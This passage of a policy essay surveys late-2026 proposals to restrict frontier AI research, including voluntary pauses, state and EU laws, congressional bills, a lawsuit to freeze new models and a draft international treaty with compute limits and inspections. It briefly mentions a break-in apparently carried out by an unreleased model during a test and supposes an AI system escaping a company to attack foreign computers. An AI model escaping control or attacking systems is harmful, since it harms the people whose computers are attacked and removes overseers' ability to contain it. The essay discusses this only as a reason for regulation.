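Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. The delayed training run is the best recent evidence for this, because losing six weeks is a greater sacrifice for a frontier company than making a public statement. But Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% on the day he announced the delay. Investors may have expected caution to be profitable or regulation to protect the company from competitors, or they may have been reacting to something else. The proposed rules would also restrict Anthropic, and a company that only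 wanted protection would have little reason to ask for continued liability.

### No enforcer and no first limit

No one enforces the accord. Amodei welcomed it but argues that one company breaking its promises is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). So he wants Congress to act, and several bills are already before it. He thinks that until one passes, companies should set voluntary standards and let evaluators check them.

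OpenAI hasn't said what evidence of monitorability would let companies continue after a stop, or named the perplexity score at which they should first stop, and without a number no company can break the limit. OpenAI says that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence and that some judgement is unavoidable. That is reasonable for the final limit, but a provisional first limit would let others see what OpenAI would have to give up under the proposal. The blogger thezvi similarly worries that under Amodei's plan, a company could write a risk assessment that satisfies the law but reveals little.

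Others object that the proposals are too weak even if enforced. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. As thezvi points out, this leaves it unclear whether he would want a pause in every country.

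### Chinese developers

No Chinese company signed the accord, and American law cannot stop one from training a model in China. Amodei wants talks with Beijing but also wants to block its access to advanced chips, chipmaking machines and foreign data centres. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his September proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. It would be hard to persuade China to limit its AI while denying it the chips it needs to catch up.

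Amodei replies that export controls would preserve the American lead, and that this lead gives American companies time to be careful. He estimates that they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. If a company built two new generations of models a year and each 90-day wait delayed the next generation by the full 90 days, the company would lose about six months a year. That could eliminate a six-month lead in one year, unless Chinese developers also slowed down because they had fewer new American models to learn from.

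## Laws and treaties that would forbid certain AI research

A law can bind a company that won't join its rivals' agreement, and a rich founder who needs nobody else's money. Governments can also search laboratories, seize equipment and send people to prison. Since 1990, British law has made it a crime to do research on human embryos without a licence, or to grow an embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. The law applies no matter who pays for the research, whereas American stem cell researchers who were denied federal money only had to find another funder.

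A government's laws mostly apply only within its borders, its officials can punish only what they find out about, and in the United States the Constitution protects much of what researchers do. Lawmakers have so far hardly tried to forbid AI research. Most of the rules in force concern finished models and what companies must do when they release them.

### Rules already in force

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has two exemptions for research. One covers AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The other covers any research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, including a company's work on a future product, but it doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. A university can therefore build software that guesses emotions from faces to study how well it works,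 but an employer can't use such software on its staff, except for medical or safety reasons.

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers and order a model off the European market. The law is less clear about a frontier model that a company keeps for its own use. According to the preamble, the obligations should always apply to models with systemic risk, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before release. This gap matters more now that companies use unreleased models to do some of their AI research.

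California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days, and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A violation can cost up to $1 million. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois also has a frontier AI law, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

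None of these states requires a licence to do AI research or tells a company which methods it may try. Carnegie Endowment (2025) links the emphasis on disclosure to the controversy over SB 1047, a tougher California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Afterwards, state legislators focused more on transparency and less on liability. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in the US and abroad, on requiring companies to write and publish safety frameworks.

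California may go further. In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would let the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The cap would restrict a research method, whether or not the company released the result. But these are only recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

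### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed three substantial frontier AI bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The bills differ in how far officials could intervene in a company's research.

| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | What officials could stop |
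|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, now under revision | Dangerous models; under the July text, also a company's development work in an emergency |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | Release of an advanced model without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Release, internal use, and development that exceeds set limits |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. Its July text covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The largest developers would have to let a licensed outside organisation assess their precautions. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. If a company's actions created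 an "imminent catastrophic risk", the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict its AI development, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

Under the July text, officials could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. If research on algorithms produced a way to train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the compute, that model could fall outside the law altogether.

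Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. A company could presumably still train a model without approval and use it for its own research.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to controlling research. Government evaluators would work inside companies and test models before the companies used them internally. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs used to develop a frontier model. It could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. People could still do the same research within those limits. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but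 most other measures would start only after 18 months, by which time companies will probably have trained several more generations of models.

A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, shows how easily a law about products can miss research. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a powerful AI system, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents inside structured tests. The Hugging Face break-in began in such a test, with an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it.

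Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to permanently ban the development of superintelligence. Their summary defines it partly as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Current models already match or exceed humans on many tests and fall short on others, so a regulator or court would have to decide which abilities count.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to vote with the Democrats. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two thirds of each chamber.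 If every member voted and all the Democrats agreed, that would require about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry, though he has also said he is open to more guardrails. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the bills with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the revised one. One reason may be its treatment of state law. The original would have barred states from adding certain duties for AI developers, but the revision would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Under the revision, California could cap recursive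 self-improvement even if Congress did not.

### The suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four non-profits (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They want an immediate court order forbidding each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*).

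The suit rests on section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. Plaintiffs can use it to enforce duties set by other laws. In this suit, they argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, endangering other people's computers and violating the state's policy of developing frontier AI safely. Their evidence includes the Hugging Face break-in and the companies' own warnings. They also cite a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI acted autonomously.

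Private plaintiffs must show that they have lost money or property. The non-profits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so proving a loss may not be their biggest problem. The harm they fear most hasn't happened yet, and the companies will presumably argue that a judge shouldn't impose a freeze when legislators have already chosen how to regulate frontier models. The judge would also need a way to decide whether a new model is "more capable", a difficulty OpenAI hopes to solve with perplexity.

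State governments have made narrower requests. In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in November. Eight other states want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. A judge may find it easier to impose such conditions on one company than to freeze five. But even if the non-profits won everything they asked for, the order would not bind companies outside the case, such as DeepSeek.

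### What the First Amendment protects

American courts treat publishing research as speech, and they very rarely let the government stop a publication in advance. The best-known exception came in 1979, when a federal judge temporarily barred *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after other people published similar material, so no appeals court decided whether the order was lawful.

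Computer code is harder to classify because people can read it and machines can run it. In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. An appeals panel ruled in 1999 that his source code was speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before it could do so. A second appeals court agreed in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. In 2001, however, a third court upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs, reasoning that the order targeted what the program did and not the ideas it expressed.

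On that reasoning, the government can probably regulate training a frontier model in a data centre and selling access to it. It already restricts how scientists handle dangerous germs, even when they plan to publish the results. But a paper that explains a better training method is speech, so the government would need an extraordinary justification to ban its publication.

Lawyers disagree about the cases in between, such as publishing a model's weights. The weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read as a message, but researchers publish them so that others can check and extend their work. Some scholars argue that the First Amendment also protects experiments, because scientists can't produce their ideas without them, but the Supreme Court has never squarely accepted this. An AI company could also use the First Amendment to challenge some disclosure rules, such as required safety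 reports. In 2024 an appeals court blocked parts of a California law on First Amendment grounds because they made social media companies report on how they moderate content.

A ban on research into more efficient algorithms would therefore be much harder to defend than a limit on compute, because much of that research consists of reading, talking and writing code. Signing a treaty wouldn't remove the problem, since Supreme Court justices wrote in a leading 1957 opinion that a treaty can't give the government powers that the Constitution denies it.

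### A prohibition and a draft treaty

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter of 2023, published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. More than 100,000 people have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The statement did not specify who would enforce the ban or exactly what companies would have to stop doing.

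A month later Aaron Scher, Peter Barnett and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a much more detailed plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The US and China would lead a coalition whose members all accepted the same limits:

- Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 operations, or use more than 10^23 to train an existing model further.
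- Smaller training runs above 10^22 operations could go ahead under supervision.
- Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100 chips would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility.
- Research that brought superintelligence closer, or made cheating harder to detect, would be illegal.

The training limit is strict. DeepSeek's V3 would have been about three times over it. People could go on using existing models.

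Scher and colleagues chose a low limit for chips because people can hide a small cluster. At typical efficiency, about 1,000 H100s can perform 10^24 operations in a month. A hidden cluster of 16 would need more than five years. But 63 such clusters could together do it in a month if their operators knew how to train one model across scattered machines, which is one reason the draft restricts research on that technique.

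Better algorithms would also undermine the limit. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for three years, a model trained with 10^24 operations would perform as well as one that needed about 2.3 × 10^25 at the start. The coalition would have to keep lowering its limits, which would eventually cover ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues thought their plan would have been technically sufficient in late 2025 but warned that new methods could weaken it.

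### Checking research on algorithms

Inspectors can look for a large training run by tracing its chips and finding its data centre. They could also check what the chips are doing, though the methods for this still need work.

A new algorithm leaves far fewer traces. One person can think of it, a few colleagues can test it on a small model, and the result may fit on a page. The same experiment might make a translation program cheaper to run or bring superintelligence closer, so even an inspector who sees the code may not be able to tell whether the work is legal. A researcher could also write down the idea and wait for the agreement to collapse before trying it at full scale.

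Scher and colleagues' plan combines legal bans with interviews of researchers, auditors inside selected organisations, protection for whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. They don't claim to have a single reliable method. A country that suspected another could ask for an inspection. The compute limits would also help, because researchers usually have to test an idea on larger models to learn whether it works at scale, and they could lawfully do that only in the monitored facilities.

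Interviews and reports from insiders would probably work better for detecting forbidden research at a company with hundreds of researchers than among five friends. A large project has more people who might report it, and many of the leading experts are publicly known. But AI agents could reduce the number of people who need to know about a project. If agents run most of the experiments, interviewers have fewer witnesses to question, and the records of what the agents did become more important.

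### What Washington and Beijing have said

The US and China have agreed to much less than this. In September 2026 the American government announced a dialogue on AI between the two countries and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping talked about AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

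According to Voice of America, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement. It would restrict only how armed forces use AI, so a country could comply while training models of any size.

An incident channel could still be useful groundwork. If an AI system escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, officials would need a quick way to explain that it wasn't an act of war. Officials who have exchanged such reports for a few years may also find it easier to discuss inspections. A formal treaty would then need approval from two thirds of the US Senate.

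### Objections to a ban

Officials who enforce a research ban could abuse their power. They might use inspections to learn a company's secrets, or question scientists whose politics they dislike. They might also exempt their own military projects, as the EU's AI Act already exempts military AI. Supporters of a ban can reply that without one, a handful of companies make equally important decisions with less public control, and that courts, expiry dates and international inspectors could limit the abuse. This reply is fairly convincing for restrictions on compute, because inspectors would visit data centres and leave most people alone, but it is weaker for restrictions on algorithm research, because inspectors would have to watch people.

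A ban would also lead to deaths if better AI would have found cures sooner. Dario Amodei gives the "great benefits" of AI as one reason for opposing a halt, according to Common Dreams. Under the draft treaty, doctors and scientists could keep using existing models, and most of the benefits of stronger ones would be delayed rather than lost, but they would come too late for patients who died in the meantime. How much delay is acceptable depends mainly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is, and experts' estimates differ enormously. A ban might also hinder safety research, since researchers could no longer study how newer models misbehave.

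A government might sign a treaty and then cheat. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons and secretly built an enormous weapons programme. The convention had no inspectors to find it. The draft treaty provides for inspectors, and a secret frontier AI project would need far more equipment than a germ laboratory. Inspectors wouldn't have to find every small project if small projects couldn't get very far, but how far they could get depends on how quickly algorithms improve.

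Inspectors would have no right to enter countries that never sign. If the US, China and the main chipmaking countries all joined, they could refuse to sell advanced chips to non-members, and the draft allows stronger measures if a dangerous project continued anyway. But they couldn't recall chips already sold, so a Gulf state with a large data centre full of Nvidia chips could stay outside the treaty and offer to host researchers whose work was banned at home.
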